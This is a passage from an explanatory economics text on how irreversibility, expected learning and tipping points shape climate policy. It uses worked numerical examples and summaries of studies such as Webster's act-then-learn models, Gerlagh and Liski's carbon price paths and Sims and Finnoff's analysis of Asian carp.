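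Plants that are planned but not yet built would add to this. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2018) cites a 2016 estimate that almost $1 trillion of investment in fossil-fuel power stations was planned. That figure is ten years old and measures money rather than emissions, so it gives only a rough idea of how much these plants might add.

Baldwin and colleagues asked when investment in such plants should end if nobody can convert them to another use. Suppose everyone knows that a strict climate target will leave coal stations idle from 2045. A station built shortly before then has only a few years to recover its cost. Investors therefore stop building while existing stations still earn more than other investments, and the shortage of new stations keeps those earnings high. When the railways arrived, stagecoach companies similarly stopped buying horses and equipment,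 which drove up fares and sped the move to rail.

In their simulation of a 2°C target, investment in polluting power stations ends in 2020 if it is irreversible and continues until 2027 if owners can convert the stations into other capital. The stations already built run at full capacity until about 2045. Under a milder policy, based on the damage estimates in DICE, irreversibility makes almost no difference this century. In these simulations, irreversibility is therefore a reason to stop building early only if the eventual target is strict.

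Their model includes irreversibility but no learning about damage, since everyone knows the future from the start. They call the earlier end to investment an "irreversibility effect", but it differs from the effect that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described. It shows how much sooner a government must act to meet a strict target it already knows. A government unsure of the target also has to consider the cost of stopping too early, as the city did.

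Fuel owners who expect strict climate policy later have a reason to sell sooner, which economists call the green paradox. *A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (2024) describes a model in which the risk of future climate policy speeds up fossil fuel production. Expecting strict policy can therefore discourage new coal stations while making fuel cheaper for existing ones.

### Why expensive sectors may need to start first

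Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, study the clean equipment that has to replace polluting capital. In their model, a planner has a fixed carbon budget and must eventually bring every sector to zero emissions. Building clean equipment faster costs more per unit because skilled workers and factories are scarce. For example, retrofitting every building in a country within three months would cost far more than doing it over thirty years.

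Let *c*′ be the cost of one more unit of clean equipment, enough to avoid one tonne of emissions a year. Until the transition is complete, the best plan satisfies

(*r* + δ)*c*′ = carbon price + yearly increase in *c*′,

where *r* is the discount rate and δ is now the rate at which equipment wears out. The left side is the cost per tonne avoided. In one of their examples, an electric car costs $7,000 more than an ordinary one and avoids 1.43 tonnes a year, so *c*′ is about $4,900. With *r* at 5% and δ at 10%, the car costs about $730 per tonne avoided.

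The last term in the equation is why a government should sometimes pay more than the carbon price. If clean equipment will cost more next year because the country has to build it faster, buying some now avoids the increase. The premium worth paying is larger in sectors that are expensive to clean up or have a lot of emissions to cut.

Vogt-Schilb and colleagues compared this model with one in which a government can choose any level of emissions each year, regardless of what it built before. Both models had the same carbon budget and total discounted cost.

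| | Emissions freely chosen each year | Cuts require lasting equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first year | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Emissions cut in the first year | Up to 12 billion tonnes | Less than 1 billion tonnes |

A small first-year cut can therefore accompany a large first-year effort. In the same simulation, a $25-per-tonne option in industry can be a better investment than a $15 option in buildings. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues say this is because industry is more expensive to clean up and has more emissions to cut. But their inputs give buildings more emissions to cut, so the higher costs probably explain the result.

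This model has no uncertainty or learning either. The budget is known, and every sector will eventually need its clean equipment. If the budget might turn out to be larger, some early spending could prove unnecessary, and the case for waiting would be somewhat stronger.

### Putting learning back in

The earlier emissions model shows how long-lived polluting equipment changes the effect of learning. In the first row of its table, learning raised today's emissions because a government could cut emissions deeply after bad news. Suppose instead that today's emissions come from equipment that will still be running later and that the government cannot scrap.

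| Share of today's emissions that must continue | Emissions today, no learning | Emissions today, perfect learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 2.86 | 3.06 |
| 80% | 2.86 | 2.61 |

A government expecting no news would emit the same amount in both periods, so its equipment doesn't restrict it. But a government that expects to learn may get bad news and want to cut emissions further than its equipment allows. Once more than about 63% of today's emissions must continue into the second period, expected learning lowers today's emissions instead of raising them.

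The share depends on the sector and on how long the news takes to arrive. At the rates of wear that Vogt-Schilb and colleagues use, about half of today's transport equipment would remain after ten years, compared with 78% in energy and 84% in buildings. In this example, a ten-year wait for news would favor higher emissions from transport but lower emissions from power stations and buildings. The 63% threshold depends on the numbers chosen and would be higher if the government could scrap equipment at a moderate cost.

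### Waiting for cheaper clean technology

Clean technology has become much cheaper, and some people argue that governments should wait for prices to fall further. The city example partly supports them. If the price of a clean station will fall from 14 to 10 within ten years whatever the city does, clean power is the better choice at the start only if harm is at least 31% likely, instead of 27%.

The usual reply is that prices fall partly because people build the equipment. Economists call this learning by doing, which differs from expected learning because waiting doesn't bring it about. Baldwin and colleagues assume that each doubling of clean capacity lowers its price by the same percentage. Lower prices next year are then a reason to delay, but building this year helps lower them. Baldwin and colleagues expect the incentive to build now to be stronger in general, though the incentive to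 delay can be stronger if equipment lasts a long time and the savings come slowly.

A single company has little reason to count the second effect, because most of the savings go to later buyers. Baldwin and colleagues show that a government can correct this with a yearly subsidy, as a share of the value of clean capital, of

λ × (growth rate of capacity + rate of wear),

where λ now measures how fast the price falls as capacity grows. If each doubling cuts the price by 20%, λ is about 0.32. With wear of 4% a year, the subsidy is 7.7% when capacity grows by 20% a year and 2.9% when it grows by 5%. A city or a small country may still do well to wait for others to bring the price down, but if they all wait, this source of savings disappears.

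The evidence for the reply is mixed. Baldwin and colleagues cite a study of Californian solar installers whose costs fell with experience, but also one by Gregory Nemet in which experience explained little of the fall in solar panel prices once he allowed for other causes. They also note that in some models learning by doing has no clear effect on when to cut emissions. If research accounts for most of the price decline, a government could fund research and put off large-scale building. It would still have to meet demand in the meantime, but keeping an old coal station open for a few more years would commit it to much less than building a new one.

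## What act-then-learn climate models found

The two-period examples show which way expected learning can shift a government's policy, but most of their numbers are invented. To estimate the size of the shift for actual climate policy, economists use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. In many of these models, expected learning hardly changes what a planner should do in the next ten years, even when it changes later policy a great deal.

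### How an act-then-learn run works

In a model such as DICE, production causes emissions, emissions raise the concentration of carbon dioxide, and the extra carbon dioxide warms the air and, more slowly, the deep ocean. Warming then destroys part of what the economy produces. If we express the cost of abatement and the damage from warming as shares of output, what people can consume is

(1 − abatement cost) × (1 − damage) × output − investment.

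Cutting emissions lowers consumption now and raises it later. The planner picks the path that gives the highest total welfare after discounting.

An act-then-learn run adds a tree of possible states, such as a mild climate and a severe one, each with a probability. Until a set date, the planner can't tell the states apart and has to follow a single policy. On that date, the planner learns the true state and chooses a policy for it. The modeler solves the tree backward, first finding the best later policy for each combination of state and initial policy, then choosing the initial policy with the best average result.

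For example, a planner can cut emissions now and again later. Cutting *x* units in either period costs *x*²/2, and the planner can cut at most 7 units later. The climate is equally likely to be mild or severe. If the planner balances costs against damage, each unit of emissions causes damage of 2 in the mild case and 6 in the severe one. If the planner must instead keep warming below a fixed limit, the two cuts must total at least 4 units in the mild case and 12 in the severe one. The table gives the best first cut.

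| | Average case known from the start | True case revealed before the second cut | Nothing ever revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner balances costs and damage | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Planner must stay below a limit | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The learning effect is the difference between the last two columns. The difference between the first two shows how far the planner should hedge. Webster points out in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy* (2000) that several well-known studies measured only the second difference. Manne and Richels's 1992 book on "greenhouse insurance", for instance, compared the best policy under certainty with the best policy under uncertainty that would later be resolved. That comparison helps a government decide how much insurance to buy, but it can't show whether the prospect of learning made the best amount larger or smaller.

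### A large model with almost no learning effect

Webster ran the full comparison with a model from MIT that has twelve trading regions, ten production sectors and a simplified atmosphere and ocean. The model was too slow to run as often as the decision tree required, so Webster used simpler formulas that reproduce its results to within 1% of the mean. The industrialized countries set one limit on the growth of their emissions for 2010–2019 and another for 2020–2100. In the learning run, they learn the true state before they set the second limit.

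Three quantities are uncertain, which gives eight possible states:

| Uncertain quantity | Value with 80% probability | Value with 20% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide | 2.5°C | 4.5°C |
| Rate of mixing into the deep ocean | 2.5 cm² per second | 0.5 cm² per second |
| Economic damage from 3°C of warming | Low | Eight times as high |

After 2020, there is an 80% chance that learning leads the countries to emit more than they would have without it, a 14% chance that it leads them to emit less, and a 6% chance that it makes no difference. But before 2020, the best policy in both runs is to set no limit.

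This result is weaker than it looks. When the best policy is already to do nothing, the countries can't respond to expected learning by doing less, so the run could not have shown learning favoring higher emissions. The planner also chose from only eight levels of control, which would hide a small change in either direction.

Webster's further tests partly address these doubts. Changing the probability of high damage from zero to one made no difference. Learning had an effect only when Webster raised the probabilities of high climate sensitivity and slow ocean mixing to 85% each and the probability of high damage to between 95% and 97.5%. It then favored stricter early limits, but no survey of experts supported these probabilities. Webster also fitted smooth cost curves to the model to allow for intermediate policies. On those curves, the best first-period policies with and without learning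 differed by about 0.1%.

Earlier models had also shown small effects, but in different directions. Webster reports that learning led to more early abatement in work by William Nordhaus, the economist who developed DICE, and to less in work by Ulph and Ulph.

### Why a decade of emissions matters so little

Learning can affect today's choice only if today's choice changes the marginal cost or benefit of the later one. Webster proves this for two-period problems. In the example above, the planner who balances costs and damage cuts 2 units later after good news and 6 after bad news. Neither number depends on how much the planner cut earlier, because every unit of emissions does the same harm and earlier cuts don't change the cost of later ones. The planner therefore has no reason to adjust the earlier cut in anticipation of the news.

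In the MIT model, the two periods are only weakly linked. Early emissions slightly reduce the ocean's ability to absorb carbon later, and some equipment built in the first period stays in use in the second. Damage adds little to the link. Warming rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each added tonne causes a little less warming than the one before. If damage rises with the square of warming, each additional degree does more harm than the last, and the two effects nearly cancel. One more part per million does only about 2% more harm at 550 parts per million than at 528, and it takes a decade at the present rate to add those 22 parts. A government that emitted nothing for ten years would therefore face almost the same later choice as one that kept emitting at the present rate.

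Other features of earlier models may also have kept the effect small. The zero limit on emissions never bound in Kolstad's or Ulph and Ulph's simulations, ten years of emissions added little to a large stock, and some models gave the planner logarithmic utility, which makes the two effects of learning cancel.

The weak connection between the periods seems to be the most general reason that learning rarely changes the best policy. It includes the zero limit as a special case, because the periods are strongly connected when that limit binds. Logarithmic utility can't explain Webster's result, because his planner minimizes discounted consumption losses and is therefore risk-neutral. The short first period doesn't fully explain it either, because learning still almost never changed the best policy when Webster extended that period from ten years to forty.

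### Why uncertainty can matter more than learning

Even a planner who will never learn anything has to account for bad outcomes. If damage is proportional to the square of warming, the values in Webster's table imply that expected damage is about 3.5 times the damage in the most likely state. Planning for the most likely state therefore leads to far too little action, regardless of what anyone expects to learn later. But expected damage is only about 8% higher than the damage a planner would calculate from the average of each uncertain quantity. A claim that uncertainty greatly changes climate policy may therefore depend on whether the comparison is with the most likely case or the average one.

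In the 1990s the Energy Modeling Forum, which compares results from different modeling teams, invited its members to test whether the possibility of a calamity justified extra abatement. Yohe's *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences* (1996) was one response. Yohe's *Hedging and tolerable windows* (1997) sums up the group's work and reports that hedging against even very harmful but unlikely outcomes added only a small premium to the most efficient carbon tax.

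Uncertainty about whether a policy will work can even favor doing less. Yohe (2007), in *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy*, takes up a model that the economist William Brainard devised in 1967 and that central bankers still cite. If a policy's effect per unit has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the best amount of it is

1/(1 + *s*²/*m*²)

times what it would be if the effect were certain. When the standard deviation is half the mean, that is 80%.

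Yohe adds that if a policy tightens when damage proves severe and relaxes when it doesn't, it has its largest effect when the economy most needs it. This makes climate policy a larger part of the best mix of policies. The argument is a reason to design a policy that can respond to new information, but not a basis for deciding how strict the policy should be beforehand.

### Assumptions that strengthen the effect

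Webster tested a stronger connection between early and later abatement by letting early abatement make later abatement cheaper, as it would if a carbon price encouraged companies to invent better technology. Learning then changed the best early policy over a wide range of probabilities. It made the best early limits stricter when expected damage was moderate and looser when expected damage was high.

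A small example shows how expecting to learn can favor acting sooner. An early program lowers the cost of a deep emissions cut later from 10 to 4, and the cut prevents damage of 20 if the climate proves severe. If the chance of a severe climate is 20%, a planner who will never learn expects the cut to prevent damage of only 4. That just covers the lower cost, so the program isn't worth paying for. A planner who will learn makes the cut only if the climate is severe. The program then has a 20% chance of saving 6, an expected saving of 1.2, so this planner should start it if it costs 1.

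Now let the chance of a severe climate be 40% and the program cost 3. A planner who will never learn can start the program, make the deep cut and come out ahead by 1. For a planner who will learn, the program has a 40% chance of saving 6. That expected saving of 2.4 is less than the cost, so it is better not to start. Expected learning favors early investment in the first case because it raises the chance of using the technology above zero. In the second case it lowers that chance from 100% to 40%, which makes early investment less worthwhile.

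In a later version of DICE with uncertain technological change, Webster finds that early emissions cuts also improve the odds of technological progress. This benefit raises the value of early cuts directly, so it shouldn't count as an effect of learning, but it also creates the kind of connection between periods that is necessary for learning to matter.

Political inertia is another such connection. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), Webster argues that American and international policy changes so slowly that a government should make larger cuts in the near term. If a weak policy today makes a strict one harder to adopt later, the usual act-then-learn run overstates the planner's ability to respond to bad news, because it lets the planner switch to any policy as soon as the news arrives.

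Webster (2002), the journal version of the MIT study, concedes that most climate models have the same weak connections between periods. The small learning effect is therefore partly a result of what modelers left out, including abrupt climate change. The finding is good evidence that expected learning has little influence when damage is gradual and only a few years of emissions are involved, but it doesn't show that the same is true where early choices greatly change later ones.

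A small effect also does not support the popular argument for waiting. In *Learning and climate change*, O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues (2006) report a clear consensus that the prospect of learning does not justify postponing emissions cuts. Their co-authors include Kolstad and Alistair Ulph, whose models had found that learning could favor higher emissions today. The two positions are compatible because learning could justify slightly smaller cuts now without justifying a delay.

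### Fixed temperature limits

In DICE, the effect of learning on near-term policy depends strongly on whether the planner balances costs against benefits or aims to stay below a given temperature. The problems differ because, under a temperature limit, each tonne emitted today means one less can be emitted later.

The second row of the earlier table shows why. A planner who will never learn has to prepare for the severe case, which requires 12 units of cuts, and so cuts 6 units in each period. A planner who will learn can wait to see whether the case is severe. This planner would like to start with 4 units, but the severe case would then require 8 more, and at most 7 can be cut later, so the best first cut is 5. Expected learning lowers the first cut from 6 to 5, while uncertainty that will later be resolved raises it from 4 to 5. Ha-Duong and colleagues' results for an unknown ceiling on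 carbon dioxide had the same pattern.

Both sides in a debate about climate policy could correctly cite this example. An uncertain planner who expects better information should cut emissions more than a planner who knows that the average case is true, but less than an uncertain planner who expects no better information.

The limit on how fast a government can cut emissions later matters in practice. Yohe describes a 2004 exercise with Natasha Andronova and Michael Schlesinger in which some temperature targets became impossible to meet if governments made no cuts for thirty years. The planner in the exercise would learn the climate sensitivity around 2030, and it could be anywhere from 1.5°C to 9°C. A planner who had made no cuts by then could learn the exact value and still be unable to meet the target it called for. A modest early policy served as insurance by keeping the strict targets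 within reach until the planner knew whether they were necessary.

In *Hedging and tolerable windows*, Yohe limits both the amount and speed of warming. He finds that the possible long-term cost of staying within both limits seems to justify unusually severe emissions cuts in the short term as insurance, and he presents this as a hypothesis for more detailed models to test.

Like Ha-Duong and colleagues' results, these depend on treating the limit as absolute, so the worst case strongly influences policy even if it is unlikely. If climate sensitivity has no clear upper bound, a planner who never learned could not guarantee staying below any limit. Governments usually accept some chance of missing their temperature targets, and the strength of the case for early cuts then depends on how large that chance is.

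### What earlier knowledge is worth

Information can be valuable even if expecting it doesn't change today's policy. In the first row of the table, the planner makes the same first cut with or without learning, but learning the true case improves the second cut, a gain worth 2. In the second row, the information saves 11.25 on average, because the planner no longer has to prepare for a severe climate that may not exist.

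*What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?* (Nordhaus and Popp, 1997) uses a probabilistic model of the climate and the economy to estimate that resolving uncertainty about global warming a year sooner is worth between $1 billion and $2 billion. At that rate, resolving it ten years sooner would be worth $10 billion to $20 billion. This is a strong argument for funding research, but the sum is small relative to the world economy and would not make up for much additional damage during a delay.

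Knowing the damage from climate change and the cost of reducing emissions would provide 75% of the value of resolving all the uncertainties in the model, which suggests that economic research deserves a good share of research funding. The estimate assumes that governments respond to the information with the best available policy, and a government that ignored the information would gain nothing from it.

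### Learning from the temperature record

In an act-then-learn run, the planner learns the truth on a fixed date, whatever it does beforehand. In other models, such as Jensen and Traeger's, the planner learns gradually from each year's temperature. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes survey models of this kind in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, and the earliest they list is by Kelly and Kolstad (1999). Learning about climate sensitivity in such models can be extremely slow.

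Their own model shows why. Climate sensitivity depends on a feedback factor *f*, which measures how much changes such as extra water vapor and melting ice amplify the initial warming. The sensitivity is

1.2°C/(1 − *f*).

The planner's beliefs about *f* start as a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The mean corresponds to a sensitivity of 3.4°C, two standard deviations below it to 2.0°C, and two above it to 13.3°C. Symmetrical uncertainty about feedbacks therefore gives lopsided uncertainty about warming, with a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are unlikely but their probability falls slowly as they get more extreme.

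Each year the planner updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule. If *V* is the variance of the beliefs about *f*, *T* the warming so far and *N* the variance of the random noise in the temperature reading, then

1/(new *V*) = 1/*V* + (*aT*)²/*N*,

where *a* measures how strongly *f* affects next year's temperature. Hwang and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise at 0.1°C. To see what this implies, let *a* be 0.07. With 1°C of warming, raising *f* from 0.65 to 0.78 makes next year only about 0.009°C warmer, which is less than a tenth of the noise. If warming stayed at 1°C, it would take about 120 years of readings to halve the variance of the planner's beliefs. At 2°C it would take about 30.

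The planner learns faster when emissions are higher, because a warmer world gives a clearer signal. But the added warming also causes the damage that the information is supposed to help prevent. Faster learning under higher emissions also contradicts the assumption, made in most act-then-learn runs, that information arrives at the same time whatever the policy.

Hwang and colleagues let the planner buy information separately by paying for more weather stations, ships and buoys. In their estimates, measurement error accounts for 36% of the variance of the noise, and natural variation for the rest. Doubling the $950 million already invested in temperature measurement would halve the variance of the measurement error but reduce the total variance of the noise by only 18%. Even with perfect instruments, the planner would need about 77 years at 1°C of warming to halve the variance of its beliefs,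 instead of 120.

The planner in their model nevertheless invests far more in measurement than governments do now. The faster learning lowers the best carbon tax, especially when the risk is greater. This makes sense for a risk with a fat tail, because part of the tax is a precaution against very high climate sensitivity, and better measurements help the planner rule that out or respond to it sooner. The result supports spending on measurement, but it supports a lower tax only if the government also makes that investment.

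The speed of learning in these models also depends on how much else is uncertain. If nobody knows how quickly the ocean takes up heat, a slow rise in temperature could mean either that the climate is not very sensitive or that the ocean is delaying the warming. Learning then takes longer, unless the planner uses other observations, such as sea level rise.

### Planning for uncertainty in newer models

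A simpler way to handle uncertainty is Monte Carlo analysis, in which modelers run a model hundreds of times with different values and look at the spread of results. When they run DICE this way with a target of 1.5°C after a temporary overshoot, the best level of emissions in 2050 ranges from 14 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to minus 12 billion. But the planner in each run already knows the true climate, so the spread shows how much there is to learn, and none of the policies is a hedge against uncertainty.

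Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change*, therefore recommend recursive models, in which the planner chooses a policy each year, knowing that the future is uncertain and that later choices can respond to it. Jensen and Traeger's study of ambiguity used this approach. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) also models uncertainty that unfolds over time. It finds that risks to the economy and the climate substantially raise the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from emitting one more tonne. By 2100 the cost has a significant probability of being ten times what it would be without those risks. This effect is much larger than the small premium in the work that Yohe summarized, but it combines the effects of uncertainty and of being able to respond, without showing how much each contributes.

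Solving such models takes a lot of computing power, and most research that plans for uncertainty in advance has been limited to theory or simple illustrations. The more detailed scenarios assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) usually start from a single carbon budget, chosen to give a certain probability of meeting a temperature target. Modelers find the cheapest way to stay within that budget and only afterward calculate the range of warming that could result. The planner in these scenarios never expects to revise the budget, so they don't show how expected learning should change today's emissions cuts.

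## Learning about thresholds that may already be close

In many of the climate models above, one more tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm as the tonne before it. With a threshold, which climate scientists call a tipping point, many tonnes may do little harm until one more triggers a lasting change. Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023) gives the example of the Amazon rainforest, which could not return for centuries if it turned into savanna, even if temperatures fell back to current levels. A government that knew where a threshold lay could stop emissions just short of it. In practice, it has to decide how much more to emit without knowing, and emitting more is one way to find out.

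### A threshold somewhere between 0 and 10

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10 units of accumulated stock, and that everyone notices immediately if the stock crosses it. A planner who has reached 4 safely knows that the threshold lies somewhere in the remaining 6 units, so the next unit has a 1 in 6 chance of crossing it. After *s* safe units, the chance is 1/(10 − *s*).

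| Stock reached safely | Risk of the next unit | Risk of crossing on the way to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 6 | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each safe unit makes it more likely that the planner will reach 8 without crossing the threshold, but it also makes the next unit riskier. This rise in risk depends on the planner's starting beliefs. If the threshold had no upper limit and each unit was a fifth less likely to contain it than the unit before, the risk of the next unit would stay at 1 in 5 however far the planner had gone. Choosing starting beliefs is difficult for climate policy. Titton (2026) notes in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points* that it is hard to assign probabilities to many tipping points at all.

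Now suppose each unit brings a benefit of 4, and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 30 after allowing for everything that follows. The first unit has an expected loss of 3, so the planner takes it. The fourth has an expected loss of 30/7, or about 4.3, so the planner stops at 3. A planner who knew that the threshold was at 5, its average position, would have continued to 5. Uncertainty therefore makes this planner more cautious. But if the loss is only 15, the planner who doesn't know where the threshold is continues to 7, while the one who knows still stops at 5. The planner who knows has more reason to stop there, because the next unit would certainly cause the loss instead of only possibly causing it.

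Something similar can happen in larger models. Pommeret and Prieur cite a 2004 article by Klaus Keller, Benjamin Bolker and David Bradford, which added learning and a possible collapse of the ocean's thermohaline circulation (currents driven by differences in temperature and salt) to a model of economic growth. They found that large emissions cuts could be worthwhile to avoid or delay even fairly small damage, including when the planner expected to learn more. However, uncertainty about the carbon dioxide level that would trigger the collapse, and about the damage it would do, could make smaller near-term cuts best.

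### Research, safe passage and crossing

A planner can learn about a threshold from research before reaching it, from passing a level safely, or from crossing it. These ways of learning have different implications for what to do now.

Research is the clearest reason to hold back. Suppose the planner is at zero, crossing the threshold causes a loss of 30, and a study due next year will reveal where the threshold lies. Taking the first unit now brings a benefit of 4 and a 10% chance of crossing, so it is worth 4 − 3 = 1, and the planner would take it if no study were coming. Waiting is worth 3.6 if a year's delay does no harm, because there is a 90% chance that the unit will prove safe and can be taken next year. The argument for waiting works only if the stock stays below the threshold until the results arrive, which may be difficult if past decisions have already committed the planner to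 further emissions.

A planner can learn that a unit is safe only by emitting it. In the example, this gives no extra reason to emit, because each safe unit makes the next one less attractive. With other beliefs, expected learning can favor emitting more now. Suppose a planner at 4 thinks there is a 1-in-6 chance that the threshold lies in the next unit and that otherwise there is no threshold. The next unit is worth 4 − 5 = −1 on its own. But if it proves safe, the planner can emit another without risk, so the two together are worth −1 + (5/6 × 4), or about 2.3.

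A planner who discovers a threshold by crossing it learns too late to prevent the change, but can still adapt to it. This prospect favors holding back if a smaller stock would make the changed world easier to manage. In *Optimal Policy in a Tipping Climate*, Lemoine models thresholds that change how the climate system behaves, so the loss from crossing depends on how the policymaker then responds. The best policy before crossing depends on the kind of change expected. In the model, the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax by a growing amount over time and lowers optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C.

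Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel (1996) worked out what safe passage implies for a planner who manages a stock over many years. *The Economics of Tipping Points* (Li, Crépin and Lindahl, 2024) explains the result using a natural resource, where the danger is letting the stock fall too low, whereas a pollutant is dangerous when its stock rises too high. If the stock of a pollutant has never been higher than it is now, the present level must be safe, and only a further increase is risky.

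As a result, there is a range of stocks at which the best policy is to keep the stock where it is. Suppose the planner in the example would go to 8 if there were no threshold. Starting from zero, the planner stops at 3. But a planner who learns of the risk only after reaching 6 without crossing shouldn't continue to 8, and shouldn't go back to 3 either, because that would give up benefits without making anything safer. For a pollutant that decays, keeping the stock constant means emitting just enough to replace what decays, so the threshold lowers emissions permanently.

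Li and colleagues contrast this with a threshold that shifts at random, so a level that was safe last year may not be safe this year. The planner then learns nothing from passing a level safely. Lowering the stock does reduce the risk in this case, so a planner who finds the stock too high has a reason to bring it down.

### Three paths for the carbon price

Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger (2014) added an unknown temperature threshold to the DICE climate model. Thomas Lontzek, Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Timothy Lenton (2015) instead used a hazard rate that rises with warming. In *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, Gerlagh and Liski (2018) modeled a planner who doesn't know whether serious damage will ever come. The table shows how the carbon price behaves in each model while the damage has not happened.

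| Model | What sets off the damage | What the planner learns beforehand | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | Passing an unknown temperature | Every temperature reached so far is safe | Changes little at first, then grows faster than the economy |
| Lontzek and colleagues | A chance event, more likely in a warmer world | Nothing about the risk | Starts considerably higher, then grows more slowly |
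| Gerlagh and Liski | An event that may never come | Each decade without damage makes it less likely | Grows more slowly than the economy |

Lemoine and Traeger's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to a maximum temperature, as in the example from 0 to 10. According to Gerlagh and Liski, warming of about 0.2°C per decade carries a risk of about 5% each decade in their model, which implies that the threshold could lie anywhere in the next 4°C or so. After another 2°C of warming without crossing it, the same 0.2°C would carry a risk of 10%. This rising risk helps explain why the carbon price rises so quickly.

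In the model by Lontzek and colleagues, the hazard rate rises from about 0.25% to 1% a year along the expected path of warming, and the event has about a 50% chance of happening by 2200. Unlike in Lemoine and Traeger's model, the risk remains even if warming stops. A tonne emitted today therefore adds to the danger in every later year that it keeps the world warmer, which probably explains why the price starts so high. According to Gerlagh and Liski, two related models by Cai and colleagues, from 2013 and 2015, treat the climate as stable up to 1°C of warming and make the hazard proportional to warming beyond that. At 2°C of warming, the risk in these models is 1.5–2% per decade.

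Gerlagh and Liski's planner starts with an 80% belief that damage will eventually come. If it is coming, it has an 8% chance of starting in any decade. After *t* decades without damage, the planner's belief is

0.8 × 0.92^*t*/(0.8 × 0.92^*t* + 0.2).

That is about 64% after a century. The carbon price is proportional to this belief multiplied by the size of the economy. The last column of the table below shows what the price would be if the planner's belief stayed at its 2020 level.

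| Year | World income (trillion euros a year) | Belief that damage will come, none seen so far | Carbon price (euros per tonne) | Price if the belief had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 78 | 79% | 14 | 14 |
| 2050 | 146 | 74% | 25 | 27 |
| 2100 | 304 | 65% | 46 | 56 |
| 2200 | 703 | 45% | 76 | 133 |

Eighty years without damage lowers the price in 2100 by less than a fifth, while the growing economy roughly quadruples what is at stake. For the price to stay level until 2050, the absence of damage would have to be about four times as informative. Gerlagh and Liski chose a fairly high rate of learning from the range in earlier work, which makes a rising price harder to obtain in their model. If damage does appear this century, the best price immediately becomes about four times as high.

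They also consider a planner who thinks that warming below some level, such as 1°C or 2°C, could not cause the damage. The absence of damage below that level is then no evidence about what happens above it, so the planner's belief doesn't change, while the date when damage could start gets closer. The carbon price grows faster than the economy until warming passes the level, and more slowly afterward, when the absence of damage becomes reassuring. This reconciles much of the disagreement between the models.

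However, their main model leaves out an important feature of thresholds, which is that emissions can affect whether and when the damage starts. In the model, emissions only make the damage larger, so the planner gains nothing by staying below a dangerous level. The model also makes lost welfare proportional to warming, so the harm from today's emissions doesn't depend on later emissions. Expecting to learn therefore has no effect on today's price. The price changes only as news, or the lack of it, changes the planner's beliefs.

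The size of the possible damage matters more than the learning. Gerlagh and Liski assume a loss of about 10.7% of output from a doubling of carbon dioxide, four times a standard estimate. Even with that loss, if no damage has been seen so far, clean sources provide only 37% of energy in 2100 under the best policy. To justify ending carbon emissions by 2100, the loss would have to be about ten times the standard estimate.

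### A costly barrier and a possible point of no return

These models leave out whether the government could recover its money if the danger turned out to be small. Sims and Finnoff (2016) include this in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*. Earlier work, including Fisher and Narain's on climate policy, found that sunk costs often have a stronger effect than irreversible damage. Sims and Finnoff re-examine this finding for a biological invasion in which the irreversible damage starts at a tipping point.

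*Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, an earlier presentation by Sims and Finnoff (2014), applied the framework to Asian carp, which have spread north through the Mississippi River and could enter the Great Lakes by the Illinois waterway. The usual view is that nobody could eradicate the carp once they were established there, but measures to stop them have large sunk costs. Sims and Finnoff therefore compare an environmental threshold, where the damage becomes irreversible, with an economic one, where the policy becomes worth its sunk cost. If the economic threshold comes first, the government acts in time. Otherwise, acting before the damage becomes irreversible would be too costly, and the damage is inevitable.

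In the simple version of Pindyck's model, a volatility of 20% and a discount rate of 4% mean that the government adopts a policy only once its benefit is twice its cost. If the benefit is proportional to the carp population and equals the cost at 20,000 fish, the government waits until there are 40,000. That is soon enough if the carp enter the lake when their population reaches 50,000, but too late if they enter at 30,000. A government that knew the threshold was 30,000 would act earlier if the added damage justified it.

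Sims and Finnoff consider tipping points triggered by a critical level of damage or by a random event. They allow the planner to be unsure how the invasion will develop as well as when it will tip. A growing population gives some warning that a critical level is approaching, so a government may be able to wait until the danger is close. But a random event, such as someone releasing a few fish on the wrong side of a barrier, could happen in any year that the government waits.

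To see how this risk weighs against a sunk cost, suppose a barrier to keep carp out of a lake costs 8 and has no resale value. If carp get in, there is an even chance that they will cause damage of 40, and otherwise they will cause none. Research will settle which within a year, but the carp may get in before then, with probability *h*. Building the barrier now is worth (0.5 × 40) − 8 = 12. If carp could never be removed, waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − *h*) × 32, because the government builds only if the research finds that carp would cause damage and the lake is still free of them. Building now is better if *h* is above 25%. Below that, the sunk cost matters more and the government should wait for the research.

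Now suppose that the carp can be removed later, but at a cost of 32, four times as much as the barrier. This makes waiting more valuable, so building now is better only if *h* is above 33%. (*Costs of reversing climate change multiply after a tipping point* reports a similar ratio for polar sea ice, which costs nearly four times as much to restore as to keep from melting.) If the risk is 30%, an official who thinks the invasion would be permanent will want to build now, while one who thinks it could be reversed at this cost will want to wait, even if they agree on every other number.

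This fits Sims and Finnoff's suggestion that beliefs about the degree of irreversibility help explain why environmental disputes last so long. They also cite different definitions of precaution. Their model covers both the timing and strictness of a policy, and a government might wait longer but then do more. Two people who both favor precaution could therefore disagree about whether to begin a modest program now.

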